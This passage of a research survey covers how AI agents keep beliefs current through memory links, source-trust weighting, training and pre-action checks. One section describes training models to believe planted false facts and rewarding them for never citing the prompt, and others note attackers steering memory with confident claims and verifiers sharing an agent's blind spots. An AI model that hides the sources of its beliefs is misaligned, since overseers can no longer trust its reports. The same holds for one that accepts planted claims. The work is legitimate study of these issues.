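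The last row matters most for an agent, and there CUPMEM did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro did with no memory system (71% and 55%). One possible reason is that a request with a false premise gives the software something to compare with its stale memories, whereas a plain request for a commuting plan does not, so the model has to account for the broken leg without being prompted. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model, so some of these failures may be due to poor planning.

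### Passing changes along the links

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's judgment about new information with explicit links between memories. The paper describes its system as a truth maintenance system for memories in natural language. The system uses four states instead of "in" and "out": active, needs verification, historical only, and superseded.

Suppose the agent's memory contains Tuesday's note of 40 units, the conclusion that the seal is available, and a decision to book the fitter. A new message reports that the shelf is empty. A language model judges that the message updates the note, so the software marks the note as superseded. The software follows the links from the note and marks the conclusion as needing verification and the decision as historical only. The original text stays in memory, so the agent can still answer questions about what it believed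 on Tuesday. PACMI answered all questions about the past correctly, compared with 42% for a rival method that rewrote old memories.

PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. But most of this advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Without that step, PACMI made 50 errors on the 100 such questions, up from 3. Turning off propagation along the links raised total errors only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had just six old memories, so the model usually saw the new evidence even without propagation. The researchers also supplied the links themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could find them.

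PACMI's rule ignores whether a belief has a second support. In the stock network, it would mark "the factory can get one seal" as needing verification as soon as the page's figure fell, even though the clerk's reservation still supported it. The benchmark included no such cases.

### Depending on a changed fact without being out of date

How much this matters depends on how often conclusions still hold after losing a premise. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a simulated supply-chain assistant. In each run, the assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored the conclusions it drew from them. The software corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived.

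Correcting the fact was not enough when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory. Accuracy on 462 later questions was 0.907 with the conclusion, 0.996 without it, and 0.991 when an unrelated statement of the same length replaced it, so the harm came from the conclusion's content rather than the extra text. The harm was greater on a public benchmark where each answer required several lookups. Keeping a stored intermediate answer that an update had made false reduced one model's accuracy from 0.921 to 0.553.

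Chae and colleagues separate three things that can be true of a stored conclusion when someone corrects a fact:

- It *descends* from the fact if the fact was among the premises it was based on, directly or through other conclusions.
- It is *sensitive to the update* if the correction changes the right answer.
- It is *stale* if the stored answer is wrong after the correction.

All three conclusions in the stock network descend from the page's figure, but only "the factory can get ten seals" becomes stale when the figure falls. A conclusion can also be sensitive to the update without becoming stale. If the agent had misread the page and concluded that the factory couldn't get ten seals, the update would change the right answer and make the stored one correct by accident. In the runs with a DeepSeek model, which made no such mistakes, only 682 of 2,630 descendants (about a quarter) were stale.

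The software therefore only needs to record links to what Chae and colleagues call a certificate, a set of premises that guarantees the conclusion whatever happens to the others. For "the factory can get one seal", the page's figure is a certificate by itself. Suppose the software records only that link. If the clerk cancels the reservation, the conclusion correctly stays. If the page's figure falls instead, the software flags the conclusion, and the agent works it out again from all the relevant premises. The agent finds the reservation and records a link to it. If the clerk then cancels the reservation, the software flags the conclusion again.

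Chae and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps every conclusion consistent with the current premises, whatever order the corrections come in. The proof assumes that the rules connecting premises to conclusions stay the same, that the agent applies them correctly, and that it can consult all the relevant premises when it reconsiders a conclusion.

Recording only the premises whose removal would have changed the conclusion can miss dependencies when the conclusion has more than one source of support. In the stock network, removing either the page's figure or the reservation alone would leave "the factory can get one seal" in place. The software would therefore record no links for that conclusion and would keep it even after both premises were removed. A tester who edits one piece of evidence at a time can miss a dependence for the same reason.

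| Links in the record | Stale conclusions found (GPT-5.6 Luna) | Stale conclusions found (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|
| Memories that a language model picked as supporting the conclusion | 98% | 100% |
| Premises that each made a difference alone | 83% | 85% |
| Random links, matched to the language model's in number and accuracy | 66% | 68% |

The language model's links led to about 6 reconsidered conclusions per run, compared with 10.8 for a complete record. But when a reasoning model chose the links, choosing them took about 100,000 tokens per run and saved only about 2,500. The tasks were short yes-or-no questions, so the links could save more if reconsidering a conclusion required a long search or a call to the supplier.

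### Choosing between conflicting records

Before software can withdraw a premise, something has to determine that it is wrong. When two records disagree, the simplest rule is to trust the newer one. Poikarayil and colleagues found that the models they tested often chose an outdated statement over a newer one beside it, and they recommend that memory systems mark outdated facts as inactive. They cite a paper by Reddy and Challaram that advises against asking a language model to track which facts are current and proposes a fixed rule instead. Unlike a language model, a program that applies such a rule won't prefer an old value just because it was common in the training text.

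But the rule fails when a record has a false date, and it depends on recognising when two records are about the same thing. Tether is more cautious about newness, because conclusions that depended on an older version of something may still be correct. When a newer version appears in memory, the agent must recheck those conclusions. Tether's rule withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still correct.

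"Newest wins" also lets any later mistake overwrite a good record. A fixed rule can avoid this by leaving some disputes open. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a rule-based system that made 67.8% fewer wrong overwrites than "newest wins" on one benchmark and 45.3% fewer on another, though it also decided fewer cases. *MoM* (2026) describes a memory system that stores both sides of a conflict until a later check settles it. The system then answered 97.9% of questions correctly, compared with 57.1% for a store that kept the raw reports and left the model to reconcile them each time.

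Another approach is to weigh the records by how reliable they are. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a memory called Nous that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it by Bayes' rule. Each statement has a reliability r between 0 and 1. If there are only two possible values, such as "in stock" and "out of stock", a statement multiplies the odds of the value it asserts by

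r / (1 − r)

A statement with r = 0.95 multiplies the odds by 19, and one with r = 0.5 leaves them unchanged. One statement at 0.95 outweighs fourteen contrary ones at 0.55.

On a subset of LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, this was no more accurate than "newest wins", because people in those conversations seldom contradicted themselves or passed on doubtful claims. Singh then wrote 60 scenarios with changing and conflicting statements and had a model judge reliability from wording such as "maybe" or "confirmed". When confident statements were usually true, Nous scored 100%, "newest wins" scored 67%, and a language model that read all the statements in order scored 90%. When the true statements were hedged and the false ones confident, Nous scored 0% and "newest wins" scored 42%.

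An attacker can exploit this by writing confidently. False statements with phrases like "Confirmed" received an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore capped each statement's reliability according to its source. In a simulation that capped an untrusted source at 0.2, 50 false statements from that source failed to overturn four trusted ones.

The cap also blocks true corrections. When these came from a source capped at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. With two possible values, the formula even treats a statement with r below 0.5 as evidence against what it asserts. A genuine "sold out" notice from a low-trust website would therefore make the purchasing agent more confident that the seal is in stock.

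Singh assigned the trust levels by hand. The defence failed completely when a false statement reached memory through a trusted tool, unless the statement was still labelled with its original source. Singh did not build the tracking needed to preserve that label, and ordinary summaries often drop a claim's source, as described earlier.

### Missing links and unnoticed changes

Identifying which beliefs depend on which is much harder than following those links once they are recorded. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) reports that, when given the true dependencies, its program took under a microsecond per retraction to find every affected statement, including those affected indirectly.

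Tether recorded almost all of them when the user stated a dependency in the same session as the verdict. In a further experiment, the user sometimes stated it in a different session:

| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded | Failing items published |
|---|---|---|
| Same session as the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
| An earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
| A later session | 66% | 22.1% |

The agent published only 1 of the 370 failing items whose links were complete, but 40 of the 81 with a missing link. The results also depend on which model writes the records. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both wrote the memory and acted on it, the agent published 30% of failing items even with dependencies stated alongside verdicts. About half of these mistakes came from missing links, and the rest from failures that the model never recorded.

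Unstated dependencies are harder still. In *TRACE* (2026), a language model first proposes many old statements that a new one might invalidate, then checks each against the new one more carefully. For example, a change of destination should cancel recommendations for the old destination, but a later conversation about trains shouldn't cancel an itinerary. According to the paper, this process may miss some dependencies. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) adds that wrong judgments can cause needless revisions as well as missed ones. For example, a purchasing agent might needlessly cancel a repair for which it had a seal.

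Some premises have no recorded source. If the agent knows from its weights that the seal withstands 120 °C, the software can list this as an assumption but can't link it to the catalogue it came from. If the catalogue were corrected, the assumption would stay the same unless someone linked the two.

Even a complete set of links can't keep beliefs up to date unless someone notices when a premise has failed. In Chae and colleagues' experiments, the corrections arrived on a schedule. Tether's agent had to pick them up from conversation, which caused 11 of its 15 remaining mistakes in the main experiment. In those cases, the user had mentioned a failure in passing, and the model recorded the news without changing the verdict on the item concerned. Another test used 24 real security advisories for software libraries. When the user mentioned these only in passing, the agent published about two-thirds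 of the versions they covered, whether or not it used Tether.

Suppose the purchasing agent believes the seal is in stock until its memory marks the page's figure as wrong. When the shelf is empty, this happens before the order 60% of the time, and the links then lead to the belief in 95% of those cases. The belief's sensitivity is therefore 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. Perfect links would raise it only to 0.60.

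In Nous, probabilities drift towards complete uncertainty unless new evidence arrives. If a belief keeps 90% of its strength each day, a 98% confidence that the seal is in stock falls to 73% after a week. The confidence falls by the same amount whether or not someone has bought the last box, so decay alone can't make the belief track whether the seal is in stock, but it can prompt the agent to check the page again. Singh's experiments provide no evidence on how well the decay works.

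## Can training make beliefs follow the facts?

Records and reminders leave the model unchanged, but a developer can also train the model to look for changes in the facts and act on them. Training makes an agent more likely to do whatever scored well in training, so it can teach the agent to track a fact only if tracking it scored better than ignoring it.

### When tracking a fact pays

Suppose the purchasing agent can order the pump seal from its usual supplier or buy it from a local dealer, who always has it but charges more. The developer scores each choice as follows:

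| Choice | Supplier has the seal | Supplier is out of stock |
|---|---|---|
| Order from the supplier | 10 | −40 |
| Buy from the dealer | 4 | 4 |

If the supplier has the seal 90% of the time, an agent that always orders from the supplier scores 5 on average. An agent that first checks an accurate stock page, and goes to the dealer when the supplier is out, scores 9.4. The difference of 4.4 points is the value of information about the stock, which is how much better the agent can do on average if it knows the stock before deciding.

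If the supplier has the seal 99% of the time, the value of information falls to 0.44 points, so training would discourage checking if it deducted half a point for each check. If the shelf is never empty in training, the value is zero. It is also zero if the stock varies but the same choice is always best, for example because the supplier fills missing orders from another warehouse the same day. In both cases, an agent that always believes "in stock" scores as well as one that checks.

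Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define a related idea, the response incentive, in *Agent Incentives*. A fact has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that changing the fact would sometimes change the decision. Their example is a program that predicts applicants' university grades and sees each applicant's high school but not their race. In the example, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and later grades. An optimal predictor can therefore respond to race without seeing it.

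That is a fairness problem for a university, but a factory owner wants the agent to respond in this way to the stock on the shelf, which the agent never sees either. The stock affects the page, and the page affects the order. If the agent sees only Tuesday's note, knowing about this morning's sale would still help it decide better, so the sale has value of information. But the sale has no response incentive, because nothing it affects reaches the agent before the decision, and training can't supply that missing link.

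### Training on altered documents

A model that answers questions from documents often already has the answer in its weights. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another name to see whether the model relied on the passage or its weights. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the country fought in the First World War.

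They then added altered passages to the training data, with the substituted name as the right answer. Counting only cases where the model gave the original or the substituted answer, the share of original answers fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions from the training set and from 9.3% to 0.6% on questions about news articles. With unaltered passages, accuracy rose from 21.4% to 25.8% on the news questions, but it fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions.

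How much a model relies on documents also depends on how useful they were in training. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained with a poor search engine ignored passages more often. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models rarely relied on memorised answers if they had trained with several passages from a search engine that reliably found the answer. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites evidence that finetuning on questions a model can already answer strengthens its reliance on its weights.

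*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary training data can't distinguish a model that uses the documents it is given from one that ignores them. If each question appears with only one document, then for any model that reads the documents and answers correctly, there is another that ignores them, gives the same answers and gets the same score. If each question appears with two documents that support different answers, a model that ignores them and gives the same answer both times can be right at most half the time.

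The researchers tried this with on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes its own answers and learns to match a larger "teacher" model's predictions for each next word. The student, Qwen3-4B, answered questions about scientific papers. To test it, they changed one fact in each paper, along with everything that depended on that fact, so that the paper supported a different answer. The last column covers only questions that the student answered correctly from the original paper.

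| Training | Right on original papers | Right on altered papers | Kept the old answer on altered papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Standard distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Distillation with paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Distillation with the key passage shown to the teacher | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% |

Standard distillation made the student more accurate but less sensitive to the evidence. Sensitivity fell most on questions where, before training, the student had most favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. A developer who measured only accuracy on the original papers would have seen an improvement.

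In the paired training, the researchers gave the student both versions of each paper and penalised it unless it clearly preferred each version's own answer to the other's. This recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on altered papers, but the student was still less responsive than before any distillation. Adding the altered papers without the penalty made the student keep the old answer less often but didn't help it find the new one. Showing the teacher the key passage worked best, but someone has to mark that passage for every training question.

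### Gullible and stubborn models

In all these experiments, the answer counted as right was whatever the document supported. Such training rewards evidence sensitivity, so if the document is false, the model learns to repeat the falsehood. To reward fact sensitivity, a developer would have to score the purchasing agent's answers against whether the seal was on the shelf and include stock pages that are sometimes wrong.

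Models already tend to believe a single document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which models followed a fluent passage 96% of the time when it contradicted their training. In the paper's own tests, four of five models followed such passages 94% to 100% of the time.

Making a model more suspicious of all evidence doesn't solve the problem, because it also weakens the model's response to real changes. If stock pages that contradict the agent's earlier belief are right 80% of the time, no fixed level of trust does better than always believing them.

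The agent can do better only if something distinguishes accurate pages from inaccurate ones. Suppose 80% of these pages have a recent timestamp and are right 95% of the time, while the rest are right only 20% of the time. An agent that believes the recent pages and disbelieves the others is right 92% of the time.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes an attempt to teach this distinction to Qwen2.5-7B. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, trains the model to use its own knowledge when a document seems unreliable. The table compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to high scores:

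| Training | Wrong documents in training | Accuracy with a correct document | Accuracy with a wrong document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1% | 73.6% | 14.3% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 1% | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50% | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 50% | 75.1% | 43.9% |

The paper argues that because the method helps even when only 1% of training documents are wrong, the model must be learning to recognise unreliable documents rather than how often documents are wrong. But the method's advantage with wrong documents shrinks from 17 percentage points to 3, so the training mix still matters a lot. The method also depends on the model already knowing the right answer. A genuine "sold out" notice contradicts what the purchasing agent learned in training just as a forged one does, so the agent can't use its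 weights to tell them apart.

### Learning how far to trust a source

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish good judgment from obedience. The test would pair the same question with a verified update, a plausible but false update, and insufficient evidence. It would also vary the date and source while keeping the candidate answers the same. The tester would report warranted and false switches between answers separately, much like the missed-change and false-change rates described earlier.

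There is an exact standard for how far a model should move. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a source suggests one of them. The source is right with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. By Bayes' rule, its suggestion should multiply the odds of that answer by

3r / (1 − r)

A source that is right 70% of the time should multiply the odds by seven. One that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so it should leave the odds unchanged, and a less accurate source should lower them.

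Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found that small Qwen and Gemma models didn't meet this standard. Both became more likely to choose a suggested answer even when told that the source was right 25% of the time, or never. They responded to a dog's suggestion, though less than to a professor's. Telling them that an answer was wrong did make them less likely to choose it.

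Training may be one cause. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues rewarded a small artificial model equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. The model learned to follow both, although it followed the informative source more. The researchers couldn't check whether this had happened to the Qwen and Gemma models, because they didn't have versions saved during training.

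Training can also make a model rely on reliability labels in the wrong way. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave fact-checking models several pieces of evidence, labelled by how trustworthy their sources were, then swapped the high and low labels without changing the evidence. In their view, the swap should change a model's confidence and its decision to search further, but not its verdict. Confidence and search each changed as intended in 49 of 50 comparisons, but Qwen3 models also changed between 4% and 23% of their confident verdicts.

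In the main test, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's rate of changed verdicts from 10.5% to 15.0%, while accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. The reward didn't use the trust labels, but the evidence refuted every training claim with a low-trust source, so a model could have learned to use the labels as a shortcut.

Su and colleagues trained models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, keeping the correct verdict the same. This reduced changed verdicts by 7% to 35% in four of six settings for a 4-billion-parameter model, but had no detectable effect on an 8-billion-parameter model.

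Their rule is open to dispute. Most of the changed verdicts were switches to or from "not enough information", which could be a reasonable response to a less trustworthy source. If the supplier's page shows "40 units" and an anonymous comment claims the seal is sold out, the purchasing agent's verdict should depend on which source is more reliable.

### Acting on whatever the prompt supplies

Developers can also train a model to treat facts in its prompt as its own knowledge. Synthetic document finetuning requires a new round of training for each implanted claim, but *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, by Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger, describes a version that needs only one round in total. For each set of training documents, they put a different fact in a marked part of the prompt and trained the model to continue with documents that presupposed it. They wanted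 the model to believe any new fact placed there, which would help researchers test how AI systems behave when they believe something false.

They measured how often the model acted on a false fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. For example, when the prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the trained model wrote that it remembered this and used the date to calculate the company's age.

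This is a large gain in evidence sensitivity, but it doesn't improve fact sensitivity, because the model acts on the supplied fact whether or not it is true. If software filled that part of the prompt from a live inventory database, the purchasing agent's belief could track the stock on the shelf as closely as the database did. An intruder who could write to that part of the prompt would control what the agent believed.

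The measure also counts an answer as a failure if the model names the prompt as its source. That suits the researchers' purpose, but a working agent needs to track its sources. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the supplied facts after training on at least 1,000 facts, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the marked text rather than believing it, which might be preferable for a purchasing agent.

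The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B when it acted on a supplied fact and never mentioned the source, even in its reasoning. The measured belief rate rose again, but the reward was now almost the same as the measure, so the model may have believed the facts more deeply or only learned not to mention the prompt. The researchers acknowledge this problem, so they also looked for words such as "false" in a readout of the model's activations. These words were no more prominent for the supplied falsehoods than for true facts. This is better evidence than the belief rate because the reward didn't depend on activations, but a model could produce the same result by following the prompt without representing the claim as either true or false.

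### Rewarding successful actions

Reinforcement learning can score an agent by whether its action worked, so the reward can depend on the shelf rather than on a document. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied how this affects an agent's willingness to abandon an old belief. They trained small models from scratch on puzzle games. A key normally opens a locked chest 80% of the time, but in some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If a lock has changed with probability v, then after k failures of the key an ideal player believes that it has changed with probability

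v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

The models first learned from 9 million games in which a scripted player switched to the hammer with exactly this probability. The researchers then rewarded them for completing puzzles. If only one attempt remains, switching is the better choice once the probability passes about 44%. These are the results for locks that change 5% of the time:

| Failures of the key | Ideal belief that the lock has changed | Chance of switching before reinforcement learning | Chance of switching after |
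|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

Training made the models more likely to keep using the key when one failure was probably bad luck, and more likely to give it up when two failures suggested a real change. In Nozick's terms, both adherence and sensitivity improved.

But the gain disappeared when the models had rarely seen anyone switch in time. When the early games showed a switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions made after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. Training cut the already small chance that the model would try the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and the model kept earning rewards for using it.

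The reason is that this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from the comparison. A group of attempts teaches the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and succeeds. A run had an even chance of learning to switch when the expected number of such groups was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

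A purchasing agent could face the same difficulty. Suppose the shelf is empty in 1% of training tasks, and the untrained agent buys from the dealer in 2% of its attempts at those tasks. With eight attempts per task, it would take about 23,000 tasks to produce 35 useful groups. If the developer emptied the shelf in half the tasks, about 470 tasks would be enough. The number 35 comes from tiny models in a puzzle world, so it won't apply exactly, but an agent will probably still need to practise on many changed facts.

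### Training agents to search

A search agent has to learn when to keep looking. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested search agents on a fixed copy of Wikipedia with paraphrased copies of a false claim added. The page with the right answer was still there, but adding eight copies of the claim overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that had been correct.

The copies of the false claim filled the top search results, so agents usually stopped before they found the original page. Agents that did find it followed the false claim about as often with eight copies as with one, so they were not simply persuaded by repetition.

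Ordinary training encourages this, because it gives 1 point for the right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess then costs nothing, while declining to answer never earns a point. Yang and colleagues instead gave 0 for declining when an answer was available and subtracted a penalty λ for a wrong answer. If the agent has found the original page and its answer has probability p of being right, answering is better than declining when

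p > λ / (1 + λ)

With the researchers' penalty of 0.1 for a wrong answer, the agent should answer if it is at least 9% sure. A factory owner who wanted 80% confidence would need a penalty of 4. A common training method divides the scores in each group of attempts by their spread. If the agent either answered wrongly or declined to answer on every attempt in a group, this division makes the size of the penalty irrelevant, so the researchers left it out.

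They also trained the agent on altered versions of Wikipedia. When they added copies of a true or false claim, the right answer stayed the same. When they rewrote the original page, the right answer changed, and when they deleted the evidence, the agent was supposed to decline. Before this, they had the model imitate examples of searches that got past the copies. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

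| Training | Switches to the false claim (eight copies) | Finds the original page (eight copies) | Answers correctly (eight copies) | Declines when the evidence is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Reward for right answers only | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

Rewarding only right answers made the agent slightly more accurate, but also made it more likely to follow the false claim, and it almost stopped admitting that it didn't know. EchoSpec improved both accuracy and resistance to the false claim, although the agent still answered only about one question in six correctly. The agent also declined to answer 27.8% of the time when the evidence was available, so its refusals depended only weakly on the evidence. The live web would be harder, because rankings change and some sources are compromised.

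Another approach is to reward how an agent reaches its answer as well as the answer itself. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that scores based only on the final answer miss shortcuts and hallucinations, so it adds rewards for supporting the answer with cited evidence and for connecting the pieces of evidence. These rewards could discourage an agent from repeating the first claim it finds, provided the judge awarding them isn't misled.

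### Training for calibrated probabilities

In the puzzle experiments, the models' choices improved but stopped matching the ideal probabilities, because the reward depended only on winning. A developer who wants accurate probabilities can reward them directly. A standard way is to subtract from the reward the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the seal is in stock, 0 if it isn't). An agent then gets the best average score by stating the probability it considers correct.

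Training on the average penalty gives an agent little reason to track something that rarely changes. If the seal is in stock 99% of the time, an agent that always states 99% has an average penalty of 0.0099, so perfect tracking can reduce it by only that much. If the seal is in stock half the time, the best constant answer has an average penalty of 0.25, so perfect tracking reduces the penalty by about 25 times as much.

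Emptying the shelf more often in training therefore gives the agent more incentive to track whether it is empty, but it can also distort the agent's probabilities. Suppose an ambiguous message is three times as likely when the shelf is empty as when it isn't. If half the shelves in training were empty, the shelf would have a 75% chance of being empty after this message. In a factory where 1% of shelves are empty, the chance would be about 3%. An agent that still estimated 75% there would cancel many good orders, so it also needs to learn how often shelves are empty in the factory.

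Testing a model only with true evidence can hide poor calibration. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5, a much older model, school mathematics problems with different kinds of supporting text. With no worked solution, it was right 7.8% of the time and stated an average confidence of 74%. With a correct worked solution, it was right 95% of the time and almost certain. When the researchers replaced the steps with conflicting ones, its accuracy fell to 2.3%, but its average stated confidence was 93%, higher than with no solution.

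## Can agents catch false beliefs by checking before they act?

However well a developer trains an agent, some of its beliefs will be false when it acts on them. The purchasing agent could catch such a belief by checking that the pump seal is in stock before ordering it. But checks can also go wrong, and they take time and money.

### What a check needs in order to work

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, separates two ways facts can affect what a model writes. One is inherited from training. The people who wrote the training text had measured things and corrected one another, so the model's answers may reflect their corrections. The other is live, meaning a fact that has just changed can still reach the agent and alter its output. Even training against an accurate checker provides live correction only during training.

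Reynolds gives five conditions for live correction:

1. A change in the fact reaches the agent.
2. The agent can detect that something doesn't match.
3. The check doesn't simply repeat the error that it is supposed to catch.
4. The mismatch is specific enough to show what needs correcting.
5. The correction improves the output, and does so in time.

All five conditions have to hold along one connected path. Reynolds describes a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when the readings drift. If everyone ignores the alerts, the first four conditions hold but nobody corrects the readings.

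The purchasing agent could check its belief about the seal in four ways. The last is to ask the supplier to set a seal aside, which a clerk can do only by taking one off the shelf.

| Condition | Reread the database | Ask the model again | Ask a second model | Test by reserving a seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change reaches the agent | Once someone enters the sale | Only if the input contains new evidence | Only if the second model has newer evidence | Yes |
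| The agent can detect a mismatch | Yes, if the count has changed | Only if the answers differ | Only if the answers differ | Yes, the reservation fails |
| The check has different errors | For misreadings, but not for mistakes in the database | Often not | Partly | Mostly, though the clerk may pick the wrong part |
| The mismatch points to a claim | Yes, the stock count | Only if the question is specific | Only if the question is specific | Mostly, though the warehouse may just be closed |

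The fifth condition depends mainly on the agent's software. None of these checks helps if the order goes through before the result arrives.

Reynolds has not yet tested this account on real systems, and accepts that a simpler theory, in which checks help by supplying relevant information, predicts many of the same results. One proposed experiment would compare two checkers that have the same information and accuracy but share the agent's errors to different degrees.

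### Accurate checkers can share the agent's mistakes

Suppose 10% of an agent's beliefs are wrong, and a checker misses 10% of errors. If the agent's mistakes and the checker's are independent, only 1% of beliefs are wrong and pass the check. If the checker repeats 80% of the agent's errors, 8% of beliefs are wrong and pass the check.

The checker's overall accuracy may not reveal the difference. Each of the two checkers below judges 900 out of 1,000 beliefs correctly:

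| Out of 1,000 beliefs | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs caught | 90 | 20 |
| False beliefs missed | 10 | 80 |
| True beliefs wrongly rejected | 90 | 20 |

Half of each checker's objections are correct, so a record of past objections wouldn't distinguish the checkers either. A developer has to measure what share of false beliefs each checker misses and what share of true beliefs it rejects.

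Repeating a check may add little for the same reason. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models each error as having its own chance of getting past a verifier. Suppose this chance averages 50%. If it is 50% for every error, three independent checks miss 12.5% of errors. But if the verifier always accepts half of the errors and always catches the rest, it misses 50% however many times it runs. The same applies to several verifiers that share blind spots. The paper recommends measuring these blind spots on the model's own errors, because a verifier that is excellent at catching other errors can still miss the model's.

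In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. When the researchers hid a wrong answer and asked the question again, the model gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, even after the researchers accounted for how lenient each model was. The models accepted wrong answers much less often on general images, so these rates may not apply to a stock count.

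Asking a different model helps less than its accuracy suggests. *SanSi* (2026) compares two models that were wrong on 27.2% and 25.7% of the same test questions. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 7% of questions. In fact, the second model was wrong on 68% of the questions that the first got wrong, so both were wrong on about 18.5%. (Two models that give different wrong answers still reveal that something is amiss.)

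Changing how a model expresses its answer can also reduce the overlap between errors. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models wrote formal descriptions of what a program should do. When two descriptions were both wrong, their errors matched 25.2% of the time if they used the same formal language and 21.9% if they used different ones. On a second benchmark, the figure fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

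Jin and colleagues had some success with more specific questions. When a model's original answer and its fresh answer disagreed, they wrote a question about one visible detail behind the disagreement, then had another fresh copy of the model check that detail without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. The purchasing agent would probably do better to ask "What count does the page show, and when did someone last update it?" than "Is the seal really in stock?"

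### When a check is worth making

Some checks take almost no time or compute. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) notes that a check in ordinary code takes microseconds, while a model acting as judge takes seconds and uses tokens. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) studied lightweight checks on shell commands and code edits, and found that a core group of them raised no false alarms. An agent can run checks like these every time it acts. Checking by phoning a warehouse takes longer, and is worth doing only if the answer could change what the agent does.

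Suppose the purchasing agent can't cancel an order once it has placed it. A bad order costs H dollars, buying from the local dealer instead costs an extra $40, and a call to check the stock costs $2. Let p be the probability that the agent's belief is false, m the probability that it is false and the check misses this, and f the probability that it is true and the check rejects it. The average costs are:

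- order without checking: p × H
- go to the dealer without checking: 40
- check, and go to the dealer only if the check fails: 2 + m × H + (p − m + f) × 40

Checking is better than ordering unchecked when

(p − m) × (H − 40) > 2 + f × 40

The left side is what the agent saves by catching false beliefs, and the right side is the price of the call plus the cost of false alarms. With the two checkers from the previous table, the best choice depends on the cost of a bad order:

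| Checker | Order unchecked | Check first | Go to the dealer unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Below $102 | $102 to $3,080 | Above $3,080 |
| Shared errors | Below $180 | $180 to $455 | Above $455 |

When a bad order would be very expensive, the agent shouldn't call to check, because even a reassuring answer would leave too much risk to place the order. If the checker shares the agent's errors, this is true even when a bad order would cost much less.

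Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that this three-way pattern holds more generally, although the middle range disappears if checks cost too much. They also point out that it is a mistake to score a check by how much it lowers the average risk of going ahead, because it never lowers that average. The checker with independent errors approves the belief 82% of the time, which leaves a 1.2% chance that it is false, and rejects it 18% of the time, which leaves a 50% chance. The average is still 10%, so the check helps only because the agent doesn't order when the checker rejects the belief.

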